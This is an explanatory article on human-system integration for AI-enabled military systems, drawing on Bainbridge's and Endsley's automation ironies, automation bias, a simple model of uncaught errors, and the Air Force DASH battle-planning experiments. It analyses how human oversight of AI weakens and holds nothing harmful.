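# Human-system integration for AI-enabled military systems: why handing work to automation makes human factors matter more

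## What is human-system integration, and what is claimed about it?

Human-system integration (HSI) is the work of designing, testing and sustaining a system together with the people, training, staffing and procedures it depends on. Armed forces apply it to ships, aircraft, radios and software, and more recently to AI-enabled systems, in which an AI component does part of the sensing, interpreting, deciding or acting. These components take over tasks that people used to do, which engineers call offloading. In April 2024 an office of the US Department of Defense wrote that offloading work to AI makes HSI "more important than ever", although one might expect it to shrink the human side of the engineering.

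The field grew out of equipment that people struggled to use. According to *Human Systems Integration*, an entry in SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineers, most projects used to put the technology first and leave the human side to training. These systems were hard to operate and maintain, expensive to staff and train for, performed below their potential and had a higher risk of catastrophic loss. The US Army was among the first to respond. Its 1986 Manpower and Personnel Integration programme (MANPRINT) made human considerations a standard part of acquiring a system.

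The current official definition of HSI comes from a 2022 Department of Defense instruction, DoDI 5000.95. It describes HSI as a process within systems engineering and programme management that provides "integrated and comprehensive analysis, design, and assessment of requirements, concepts, and resources" for seven domains. The department, now also called the Department of War, still uses this definition on its *Human Systems Integration* page, and Shawn Harrison repeated it in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026). A navy buying an uncrewed minesweeper, for example, faces a different question in each domain.

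| Domain | What it covers | A question about the minesweeper |
|---|---|---|
| Human factors engineering | The fit of displays, controls and tasks to human abilities and limits | Can the operator tell searched seabed from unsearched seabed on the display? |
| Manpower | The number of people and posts the system needs | How many people launch, supervise, recover and repair it? |
| Personnel | The aptitudes, skills and experience those people must have | Does the navy have enough sailors who can read sonar data? |
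| Training | The ways people gain those skills and keep them | How do operators practise for the day the automation fails? |
| Safety and occupational health | Hazards of accident and illness | What could injure the crew who haul the vessel aboard? |
| Force protection and survivability | The protection of people from enemy action and friendly fire | Does the control station's radio signal give away its position? |
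| Habitability | Living and working conditions | Can people stand long watches in the control room? |

Only the top row of the table has much to do with screens and buttons. The Department of Defense's *Human Systems Integration Guidebook* (2022) gives the formula "system = hardware + software + human". The human part includes maintainers, trainers and support staff as well as the operator, who sets up, supervises or acts on the output of the system. Practitioners call manpower the "spaces", meaning the positions to be filled, and personnel the "faces", meaning the people who fill them. A programme can fill every position and still fail because those people lack the skills the design requires. The department therefore tells programme managers to describe the expected users early on, including their eyesight and test scores, and to avoid designs that demand more than those people can do.

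The seven specialisms form one discipline because a gain in one often causes a loss in another. In the guidebook's maintenance example, if a programme cuts the number of people on a job, each of those who remain has to do more, and training costs rise. The department recommends automation as one way to cut staff numbers, but says that a manager whose design relies heavily on new technology or software to do this should keep alternative designs ready in case the technology has unexpected effects. The department also wants HSI plans to call for studies of where skills are most likely to decay. Both pieces of advice apply rather directly to AI, though neither is specific to it.

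The department's two goals for HSI are higher total system performance and lower total ownership cost. Neither goal concerns ethics. As evidence, the department cites numerous cases in which investment in HSI saved money or time and lowered risk. HSI practitioners compiled those cases, so they probably present the field favorably.

### The 2024 guide and its argument

The claim about offloading comes from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's adoption of data and AI. CDAO (2024) announced the HSI guide on 20 May 2024 as one of four frameworks for test and evaluation. The other three cover the AI model itself, including its data and robustness; the model's integration into a larger system; and the performance of the whole system in realistic operations. The HSI guide covers the interaction between people and the AI: whether users trust it,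 how much mental effort it takes to use, and how much of its working they can see. The separation matters because a model can score well on its own test data and still perform badly when a tired watch officer uses it.

CDAO wrote the four frameworks for testers, the people who plan and run evaluations of new systems, and called them a first step towards more detailed guidance. The HSI guide gives testers things to consider but is not binding, so its influence depends on how persuasive its reasoning is. Binding rules are set out in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect that December. It implements policy and assigns responsibilities for the operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

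That reasoning starts from two premises. The first is that more complex systems require more complex interactions from their users, which makes errors more likely. The second is that more autonomous systems have fewer touchpoints, the moments when an operator can give the system input, check it or correct it, so errors are harder to fix.

The office illustrates this with an autonomous minesweeper. On a conventional minesweeper, people make inputs throughout the mission, and each input is a chance to adjust. The operator of the autonomous vessel provides one set of inputs at the start, and the vessel does the rest. Suppose those inputs include the type of seabed, and the operator selects sand when the bottom is rock. A crew at the sonar would probably notice within the hour that the picture was full of clutter, and change the setting. The autonomous vessel would search the whole area with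 the wrong setting, and other ships would then navigate by its chart, which shows missed mines as clear water.

An example with invented numbers shows in what sense HSI becomes "more important" here. Suppose one mission in ten starts with a wrong setting, and each later touchpoint has an even chance of catching it. The error survives in one mission in 640 on the crewed vessel, which has six touchpoints, and in one in ten on the autonomous vessel, which has none. A better display that halved the rate of wrong settings would prevent one bad mission in every 1,280 on the crewed vessel and one in every 20 on the autonomous vessel, or 64 times as many.

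This calculation makes two assumptions that favour CDAO's conclusion. The first is that each check is independent of the one before, but an operator who has misread the seabed once may well keep misreading it. The second is that people only correct errors at touchpoints. They can also introduce them, and a crew that adjusts its equipment all day has many chances to adjust it wrongly. If the automation removes more of these mistakes than it leaves uncorrected, the autonomous minesweeper could be the safer of the two. Even then, the remaining human contribution, the starting inputs, would matter more than any single input did before.

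The premise about complexity seems shakier. Designers often hide a complex machine behind a simple control, and the minesweeper's operator arguably has less to do than the crew did. The best reply is that the difficulty moves from working the controls to predicting what the system will do. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, testified to Congress in September 2026 that statistical AI can produce substantially different outputs from relatively small changes in inputs. An operator of such a system could therefore struggle to foresee the consequences of filling in even a simple form.

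Other offices in the department have since made similar points. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on testing during development, lists HSI among the areas where testing is critical to avoid costly rework. Its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes removing operators, or greatly reducing their involvement, as a new challenge for testers. Because this agreement is within one institution, it adds little independent evidence, but it does suggest that the CDAO view is not unusual there.

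### From observing and acting to orienting and deciding

Another part of the guide's argument concerns which tasks people are handing over. CDAO explains this with the OODA loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's description of how a combatant responds to a situation. The combatant observes the situation, orients by working out what it means, decides what to do and acts. The situation has then changed, and the loop begins again. In the office's account, older technology mostly helped people to observe, as radar and sonar do, and to act, as engines and guided missiles do. Orienting and deciding were still largely done by people. AI takes on some of that work when software labels a sonar contact as a mine or ranks the possible responses.

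Automated air-defence systems were classifying radar tracks decades before the current wave of AI, so the shift from showing operators data to giving them interpretations is only partly new. The distinction is still useful for thinking about errors. An operator who doubts a radar return can look at it again, but one who receives a finished interpretation has to find the evidence behind it before they can properly question it, and the display may not show that evidence. Operators also have less time to look. The department's 2023 AI strategy listed "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" as a desired outcome (a kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it), and its 2026 strategy calls for redesigning military workflows around AI.

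Discussions of the person's role usually distinguish between humans in, on and out of the loop. Siegel's *Army Pioneers Use of Generative AI “Data Minutes” for Multi-Domain Missions* reports that Eric Jensen, a former special counsel to the department's general counsel, divides the subject this way. With a human *in the loop*, the machine cannot make the decision without a person. In common usage, a human *on the loop* supervises a machine that proceeds by itself, and can step in to stop or redirect it. A human *out of the loop* has no part in the decision once the machine is running. One system can fall into more than one category. For example, an uncrewed minesweeper might choose its own route under supervision but need a person's consent before it detonates anything.

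The phrases describe a position, which guarantees little. At the same hearing, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," as quoted by Military Times. In her view, the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge what the system recommends. The department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons likewise requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of judgment over the use of force. Whether they can depends on conditions that HSI specialists have their own terms for.

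A *mental model* is an operator's working idea of how a system behaves, used to predict what it will do. The minesweeper's operator needs one to choose sensible starting inputs, since there is little opportunity to learn by trial and error during the task. Soldiers hold such models of one another. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for the US Army, describes units so close-knit that one soldier can recognise another's silhouette and gait in the dark. The study expects civilian experience of pairing people with machines to need substantial adaptation before it fits military settings.

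*Situation awareness* means perceiving what is happening now, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. An operator with an excellent mental model of the minesweeper can still have poor situation awareness if, for instance, the vessel has sent no report for three hours.

*Calibrated trust* means relying on a system where it performs well and not where it performs badly. An operator with calibrated trust accepts the vessel's chart of sandy areas, where its sonar works, but sends divers to check rocky ones, where it does not. The best-known failure of calibration is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated output without adequate checking or to overlook whatever the automation did not flag.

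*Workload* is the demand of current tasks relative to the attention, time and effort a person has available. It depends heavily on *function allocation*, the explicit division of tasks, authority and responsibility between people and automation. A navy that gives one operator a single autonomous minesweeper probably reduces that person's workload. If it uses the freed time to give the same operator eight minesweepers, the workload may be higher than it was before automation, and highest when several vessels need help at once.

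The guide's second claim is that effective and ethical employment depend on the same interaction between operator and system. Employment is effective if it achieves the commander's military purpose, and ethical if it meets legal and moral requirements, including human responsibility for the use of force. An operator who cannot predict the system, follow its progress or correct it in time is badly placed both to fight with it and to answer for the result. CDAO therefore maps the qualities it wants testers to examine onto the department's ethical principles for AI.

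## Why would taking work away from people make the human side matter more?

The argument behind CDAO's claim is four decades old. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, proposed that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be. Her short paper is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. It contains little data, but it is valuable because it traces what happens to the part of a job left to a person once a designer has automated the rest.

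### The work that remains

Bainbridge points out that designers who try to remove operators because they consider them unreliable also make errors, which can become a major source of trouble in operation. Designers also automate only what they know how to automate. Operators are left with the rest, which may be an arbitrary set of tasks that the designer has done little to support. This division of work, which nobody really chose, is called *leftover allocation*.

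Suppose the operators of an air-surveillance centre identify 200 aircraft in a shift, and new software takes over the 190 easy ones, mostly airliners on their filed routes. The operators keep the ten hard ones, such as a light aircraft with a dead transponder or two fast jets flying low near the border. They have 95% fewer aircraft to identify. But they used to learn what normal traffic looked like that day by identifying the easy ones, and now they must judge the strange ones without that background. Bainbridge argues more generally that taking away the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder.

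The most difficult task left to people is taking over from an automated system. By then, something has probably gone wrong, and the situation calls for unusual actions. Bainbridge argues that the operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than average. But automation tends to erode the operator's skill, and a failure tends to add to the workload.

Automation also creates new tasks. Many are *invisible work*, which keeps the system running but appears in no job description or staffing plan. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which makes recommendations to the US Air Force, gives several examples for AI. Models that learn from data can fail on inputs that differ only slightly from their training data, so people may have to take on new functions without warning. People may also have to watch for signs that an enemy is deliberately feeding the model misleading inputs.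 The study's committee wanted the Air Force to create an AI maintenance workforce, comparable to the one for aircraft, to look after databases, check that models still suit the job and decide when they need retraining.

If a squadron replaces six image analysts with a model and keeps two to supervise it, somebody still has to do all this work. Unless the squadron has planned posts for the work, the two remaining analysts will probably fit it in between their other duties.

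### Losing track of the situation

A person who does a task by hand builds up a picture of it along the way. According to Bainbridge, operators hold in their heads the results of predictions and decisions they have already made, rather than raw data, and can use these results for the next ones. Building this picture takes time, and she notes that operators of manual plants may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. A person who has only been monitoring an automated plant has to act without that preparation. The resulting loss of situation awareness, and of the ability to step in, is called the *out-of-the-loop problem*.

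A sailor might supervise eight uncrewed patrol boats. If one reports an engine fault near a shipping lane and hands over control, the sailor needs to know its speed, the tide, the nearby traffic and what the boat was about to do in order to steer it safely. A helmsman on board would already know most of this, but the sailor has to collect it from a display while the other seven boats keep operating.

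Mica Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, attributes the problem to poor displays, lapses of vigilance, complacency and loss of mental engagement. Endsley is an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, known for her work on situation awareness. She cites a count of 26 automation-related accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing and work with it correctly. The count shows that the problem is real, but it leaves out the accidents that automation prevented, so it cannot show whether automation made flying more dangerous overall.

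Automation can make matters worse by hiding a developing fault. Bainbridge describes control systems that "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until it is beyond control. For example, if ice builds up on the wing of an uncrewed aircraft, the autopilot may hold the course by correcting harder and harder. The operator sees a normal flight path until the autopilot can correct no further, and then has to take over an aircraft that is almost impossible to fly. Bainbridge's remedy is for the automation to report unusual corrections as they happen and to fail obviously.

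Offloading does not always harm awareness. Bainbridge reports one set of experiments in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator. In another, pilots dealing with an aircraft emergency planned more when the autopilot was on, apparently because it freed them to think. The sailor with eight boats might likewise notice a pattern across the whole patrol area that no helmsman could see. Endsley accepts that automation can improve awareness at some moments and degrade it at others. But people are bad at telling which is happening, and an operator who does not realise that their picture is out of date has no reason to refresh it. Her meta-analysis of 37 studies found very little correlation between how aware people were and how aware they thought they were.

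### Watching for something that rarely happens

Low workload makes it harder for a person to monitor unreliable automation. Bainbridge draws on the experiments of Norman Mackworth, whose research grew out of concern about British radar operators on wartime anti-submarine patrols. She concludes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening.

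A soldier on night watch at a base might monitor camera feeds while software flags intruders. After three weeks without a miss, the software fails to flag a man crawling under a thermal blanket. The soldier is looking at the right screen but misses him too. Ordering the soldier to pay attention probably won't help much. Bainbridge observes that even under the old method of making operators keep a written log, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

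Her conclusion that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" is probably too strong, since watchkeepers do catch some rare events, but it is still a good reason to give the job to an automatic alarm. Someone then has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators have even less reason to check an alarm that is dependable.

People monitoring automation need to be able to judge what they see as well as pay attention to it. If software makes decisions faster than people can, and takes more factors into account, nobody can check its reasoning as it happens, only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge points out that if the organisation installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the two disagree. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she writes. For example, a ship's defence system might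 assign interceptors to a dozen incoming missiles in under a second. The officer in charge can see that the plan is not absurd, but cannot work out a better one in time. Crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries faced a version of this problem in 2003, with fatal results.

Bainbridge says that if people must check each decision, the computer has to use methods and work at a pace they can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. This is unwelcome to a military that buys AI partly to shorten its kill chains.

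### Losing the skill to take over

Skills decay when people stop using them. An experienced plant operator can change a setting with a few well-judged actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge warns that an experienced operator who spends long enough monitoring an automated process may become an inexperienced one. Mental skills can decay too, because people recall knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and they can recall little from classroom teaching without practice.

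An artillery battery depends on a computer to work out where to aim, and if the computer fails, the crew has to do the calculation by hand. A sergeant who did it that way for years will probably manage, but a lieutenant who practised it for one week in training may not. Bainbridge saw the same problem in industry, where the first automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which their successors could not be expected to have. Trials of a new system could therefore be misleading if veterans of the old one take part, because the results will show how well people take over in the first year of service but give little evidence about the tenth.

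*Autonomy and the Future Force* (2016), a *Strategic Studies Quarterly* article, applies this to military staffing. In the worst case, a person assigned to override a machine needs as much skill and situation awareness as someone doing the task without it. A force that adopts autonomy to save on its workforce may therefore have to reconsider how much it will save. Bainbridge goes further and suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get so little practice on the job.

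Handing work to automation also affects morale. Bainbridge describes monitoring as a very boring but very responsible job that gives operators no chance to gain or keep the abilities they need to handle that responsibility. She knew of one plant where operators switched the process to manual on the night shift when no managers were present.

All of this assumes that somebody will have to take over. Where shutting down is simple and causes little loss, Bainbridge recommends doing it automatically, which makes the lost skill matter much less. An uncrewed minesweeper that detects a fault can often stop and wait for a repair crew, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge thinks no human response is realistic. Designers can then either build a reliable automatic response or, if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable,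 not build the system.

### How automation bias arises

Many AI-enabled systems give a recommendation that a person accepts or rejects. This keeps the person busier than passive monitoring does, but it introduces automation bias. According to Endsley, people tend to anchor on the recommendation, meaning that they start from it and then gather information to agree or disagree with it, rather than reaching their own view first and comparing it with the machine's. This makes confirming evidence easier to find.

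An intelligence analyst looking at an unlabelled photograph of a long vehicle might consider whether it is a crane, a fuel tanker or a missile launcher. If software has already labelled it a launcher, the analyst is more likely to see a launch tube in the same blurred shape and less likely to study the parts of the photograph that the software left unmarked.

Some of this behaviour is reasonable. If the software has been right about 98 of the last 100 vehicles, and the analyst has another 50 to get through, accepting the next label is usually a good use of time. But wrong labels often look just like right ones. Incentives may also encourage analysts to accept labels, since an analyst who wrongly overrides the software could have more explaining to do than one who went along with it.

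But people sometimes defer to the machine less when they are busy. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 paper by H. W. Sinaiko in which operators let the computer handle most of the assignments when loads were light, and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. She takes this to show the importance of what operators believe about the computer's abilities.

Automation bias weakens the main reason for having a second opinion. Suppose the software and an analyst working alone would each mislabel one vehicle in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will mislabel the same vehicle about once in a hundred. If the analyst always adopts the software's label, both will be wrong once in ten, and the human check will catch no errors. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop" because it implies a safeguard without showing that the person affects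 the outcome.

### The automation conundrum

In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley combines several of these mechanisms into what she calls the automation conundrum: adding autonomy to a system and making it more reliable lowers operators' situation awareness and makes them less likely to be able to take over when needed. Adding autonomy can mean that the automation covers more functions, runs for longer, works at a higher level or carries out longer sequences of tasks.

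Reliability itself contributes to the problem. Operators stay alert and in practice when a system fails every day, but if it fails only once a year, they come to see checking as a waste of time. In an interview for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, Endsley said that people find it especially hard to concentrate when the system is working well. Improving the automation may therefore make operators less likely to catch its remaining faults.

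The conundrum describes a tendency found across several decades of research, but it does not specify how quickly awareness falls. It also concerns only the operator, so it does not imply that the person and machine together perform worse. A system that fails once a year with no human rescue may still be safer than one that fails daily and is usually rescued. The psychologist Christopher Wickens describes a related pattern, the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves results in routine situations but can make them more catastrophic in unusual ones. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how often unusual situations arise. In war, the enemy partly controls that frequency and has good reason to look for conditions the automation handles badly.

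In *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a news release about the paper, Endsley says the conundrum will undermine performance and safety "as long as human oversight of autonomous systems and intervention is required". A person's inability to intervene is harmless if the system never needs them to.

Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies that fits the conundrum in one respect. On average, combinations of people and AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Performance fell where the AI was better than the person and rose where it was not. Inattention could explain the losses, but people may also have trusted the AI too little and overridden good advice.

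### What machine learning adds

Bainbridge and other early researchers dealt mostly with automation that followed rules written by engineers. Endsley argues that all the old problems also apply to AI, and that machine learning, in which software derives its own patterns from data, adds new ones. Her 2023 paper presents five "ironies". The first, that AI is still not very intelligent, rests largely on evidence from the chatbots of early 2023, and later systems have made much of that evidence outdated. The other four are about what happens as AI becomes more capable, adaptive or natural to talk to, so progress does not obviously make them obsolete.

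Machine learning also makes the limits of a system's performance harder to see. An engineer can read the rules of an older radar classifier and tell its operators that it relies on speed and altitude. With machine learning, even the developers may not know which features of a scene the software is using. *Human-AI Teaming* gives the military example of a model that looks for targets in images and is moved to a new region. The relationship between what the images show and what they mean is no longer the one the model learned, a problem called concept drift, and the model's results may become irrelevant or dangerous. A model that learned from desert images may draw the same boxes around objects in a snowy forest, so its operators have to find out by experience that the boxes are less reliable there. In 2022 the National Academies committee found that the Department of Defense had no system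 for checking periodically for drift, or for telling operators how well a model suited their current problem.

Systems that change over time pose a further difficulty, because operators build their mental model of a system largely by using it, and an update can suddenly make that model wrong. Suppose a unit has learned over six months that its software confuses tractors with armoured vehicles, so its analysts always check tractors. An update fixes this error, but the software starts to confuse fuel trucks with missile carriers. The analysts are now checking the wrong thing, and the more experienced ones may be slower to notice. Endsley describes systems that improve constantly as they meet new situations, but many deployed models change only when somebody installs a new version, so a unit can at least know when to retrain its people.

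Operators already struggle to question an interpretation when they can't see the evidence behind it, and AI that answers in ordinary language makes this harder. According to Endsley (2023), people judge how much confidence to place in information by its source, its age, the conditions in which it was collected, and whether other information conflicts with it. A fluent answer can leave all of this out. An officer might ask a language model whether a bridge can carry tanks and read that it is intact. That answer may combine a satellite image from that morning, a villager's report from the previous week and an engineering survey from before the war. A staff officer who had assembled the same answer by hand would know which part was weak, but an officer who reads only the model's confident statement can't tell which part to question.

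### A simple model of uncaught errors

A small piece of arithmetic shows how these mechanisms combine, and when they do not support CDAO's claim. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let N be the number of actions a machine takes, p the chance that any one of them is wrong, and d the chance that a person catches a wrong one in time. Then:

Uncaught errors = N × p × (1 − d)

The first two factors give the number of errors the machine makes. The last is the share of those errors that people miss. The table compares a modest system under close supervision with two larger ones whose supervisors catch a much smaller share of the errors.

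| System | N | p | d | Errors made | Errors uncaught | Errors prevented by raising d by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few actions, close supervision | 100 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Many actions, weak supervision | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 20 | 14 | 2 |
| Many actions, weak supervision, very accurate machine | 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Between the first row and the second, the machine's error rate p halves, yet uncaught errors rise 35-fold, from 0.4 to 14. Halving p alone would have halved them, but the share of errors that people miss rises sevenfold, from 0.1 to 0.7, and the number of actions rises tenfold. Some of the fall in d could come directly from the rise in N, because one person on a ten-hour shift has six minutes to check each of 100 actions but only 36 seconds to check each of 1,000.

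Improving human detection also prevents more errors in the second row. Raising d by 0.1, for example through a clearer display or better training, prevents two errors there instead of 0.4. In general, the number prevented is N × p × 0.1, which does not depend on the current value of d. So the mechanisms that make people worse at catching errors let more errors through and leave more room for improvement, but they do not by themselves make each further improvement more valuable. It may also be easier to raise d from 0.3 to 0.4 than from 0.9 to 1, though the model cannot show this.

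Each improvement in detection becomes more valuable as N × p, the total number of errors the machine makes, grows. CDAO's claim depends on that growth, at least for catching errors. In the third row, the machine still takes 1,000 actions but makes only two errors, so the same improvement in detection prevents just 0.2 uncaught errors. That is half as many as in the first row, even though more errors now go uncaught. If a force uses AI ten times as much, the error rate must fall to less than a tenth of its original level before better detection starts to lose value. Whether forces use better AI for the same amount of work or far more therefore matters as much as the error rate.

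The model covers only part of HSI. Good design can also reduce p. For example, a clearer setup screen would make the minesweeper operator less likely to select the wrong seabed. The model also leaves out the correct outputs that people reject. In the third row, if the training that raises d by 0.1 makes operators wrongly reject 1% of the machine's 998 correct actions, they lose about ten good outputs to prevent an average of 0.2 errors. A useful improvement has to make people better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, because extra suspicion alone could easily do harm.

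Multiplying the result by the average harm that an uncaught error causes accounts for severity as well as number. If errors in the third row are ten times as harmful as those in the second, preventing 0.2 of them avoids as much harm as preventing two in the second. A machine that sorts supply requests and one that nominates targets could have the same N, p and d, but a commander would still have good reason to spend far more on the people who check the targets.

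## What have experiments found about people working with military AI?

Much of the controlled evidence on handing work to automation comes from laboratory simulations of jobs such as flying and process control. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pools 18 of these experiments. As automation took over more of a task, workload and situation awareness tended to fall. People performed better in routine work but worse when the automation failed, a pattern known as the lumberjack effect. The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions, which is roughly the step from orienting to deciding in the OODA loop.

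Later researchers disputed how far this pattern carries over to real jobs. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning did not find the predicted trade-off among professional operators in a nuclear power plant simulator (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the trade-off. The dispute matters here because military operators probably resemble trained plant crews more than they resemble the students who often take part in laboratory studies. A crew with procedures to follow may notice trouble that a student working alone would miss.

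### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run the best-publicised trials of AI planning tools with serving personnel. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) brings software teams together with air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons in battle. The teams spend two weeks at an unclassified site in Las Vegas writing software for one step of planning, and the battle managers try it in a simulated war.

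The first DASH, in April 2025, tested software for identifying which actions were possible and permissible for a given object, from attacking it to rescuing or resupplying it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an Air Force public affairs article, reports that battle managers worked through one scenario with their existing tools, then through similar but not identical scenarios with the new software. Their average decision time fell seven-fold. The software produced three times as many valid solutions as people alone, with a similar error rate. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the same order, with a mixed US and Canadian staff. Since the run without the software came first, some of the improvement could have come from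 practice. Giving half the crews the software first would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

In the July 2025 experiment, the task was to match weapons to targets. Published speed gains range from 16-fold to 400-fold. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave the lower figure in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The higher figure comes from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), in which Major General Robert Claude said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Both figures measure how quickly the software makes recommendations and exclude the time people need to check them.

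That omission matters because the tools produced more solutions than anyone could read. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, which is roughly 300 per problem, or one every 0.6 seconds. The tools ranked their suggestions, so a battle manager would presumably look at only the first few. The quality of those few then matters much more than the average quality of the list, but the published results give only general error rates.

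According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software was about as accurate as people. One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and Ohlund said that a single correction to its algorithm would have raised this above 90%. Claude described the mistakes as subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a recommendation to use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. To reject it, an operator has to know how the weapon finds its target and whether it is cloudy there.

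Some suggestions also lay outside the battle managers' expertise. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems, and that the software was valuable because it offered options he would not have thought of. These options help him, but they are also the ones he is least able to check.

### The 97% and the 48%

The third DASH, in September 2025, produced the most widely quoted results. Battle managers from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom worked with software from six companies and one military team to write complete courses of action, such as plans for a long-range strike or for moving aircraft to another base. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reported that machine recommendations were up to 90% faster and that the best machine solutions were 97% "viable and tactically valid". People typically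 took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

This compares the best software with typical human performance. Even if all seven tools were equally good, the best score among them would tend to beat the average by luck alone. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. The organisers did not publish the scores needed for either comparison, or the number of plans used to calculate the percentages.

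The conditions also favoured the software. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund explained that the organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Participants had about 20 pages to read beforehand, including tables of missile and jammer performance, and many forgot or misremembered details. One junior participant had no experience with electronic warfare. A crew working on a familiar problem with its usual equipment might have done much better than 48%.

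People also helped to produce the 97%. The company behind the best tool had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. In a real campaign, somebody would have to repeat that work whenever the guidance or the data changed.

Claude's July example of a bad recommendation involved weather, which the simulation for the third DASH could not fully represent. Staff had to introduce effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97% is therefore also weak evidence that the tools would now avoid that kind of mistake. The organisers said they observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant outputs, but they did not report separate results for tools built on language models.

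The Air Force evaluated the plans, according to Breaking Defense. The public accounts do not identify the evaluators or establish whether they knew which plans came from software. Because "viable" is a loose standard, that knowledge could have influenced their judgement in either direction.

The largest gap in the published results is what battle managers did with bad recommendations. In the earlier model's terms, the Air Force published some information about the number of outputs, N, and their error rate, p, but nothing about d, the share of errors that people catch. A battle manager who approved every plan from the best tool would have been right 97% of the time, while one who caught every bad plan and kept every good one would have been right every time. Readers cannot tell the two apart from these results, although only the second provides any oversight.

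The Air Force may have some of the missing evidence. Its 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on performance, workload and teaming at the July event, but the official account has comments from participants rather than figures for workload or teaming. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen told DVIDS that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that using them increased her trust. That increase was a good thing only if she could find what was wrong or missing in the outputs.

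### The follow-up trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force joined the software for all three steps into one process. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now do five or six. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that early trends resembled the previous results but that analysis was continuing.

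Joining the steps lets mistakes carry over from one to the next. If each of three steps were right 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, the final plan would be free of error only 73% of the time. The May trial was a chance to look for such problems, because the organisers asked battle managers to test the software's reasoning and report faults to developers sitting behind them. This is a sensible way to improve software, but it is less useful for predicting how people will behave in service, because people told to look for errors probably catch more of them than people trying to get through a shift.

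Another DASH followed in July. Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) shows specialists analysing operators' workload data at the event. Elizabeth Frost, who led the Air Force Research Laboratory's part in it, said that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's mental resources (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*). That is plausible, but Henley's article contains no workload scores or error rates to support it.

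### How people respond to wrong advice

The better evidence on what people do with AI advice comes from civilians. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were more prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

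This suggests that a short introductory course on AI could make some soldiers worse at using it, by removing their suspicion before they learn where the system fails. But the study compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through a course. The participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

Military personnel can be too suspicious of AI. The War Zone mentions a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a fighter pilot turned off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates how distrust, as well as automation bias, can keep people from benefiting from a good system.

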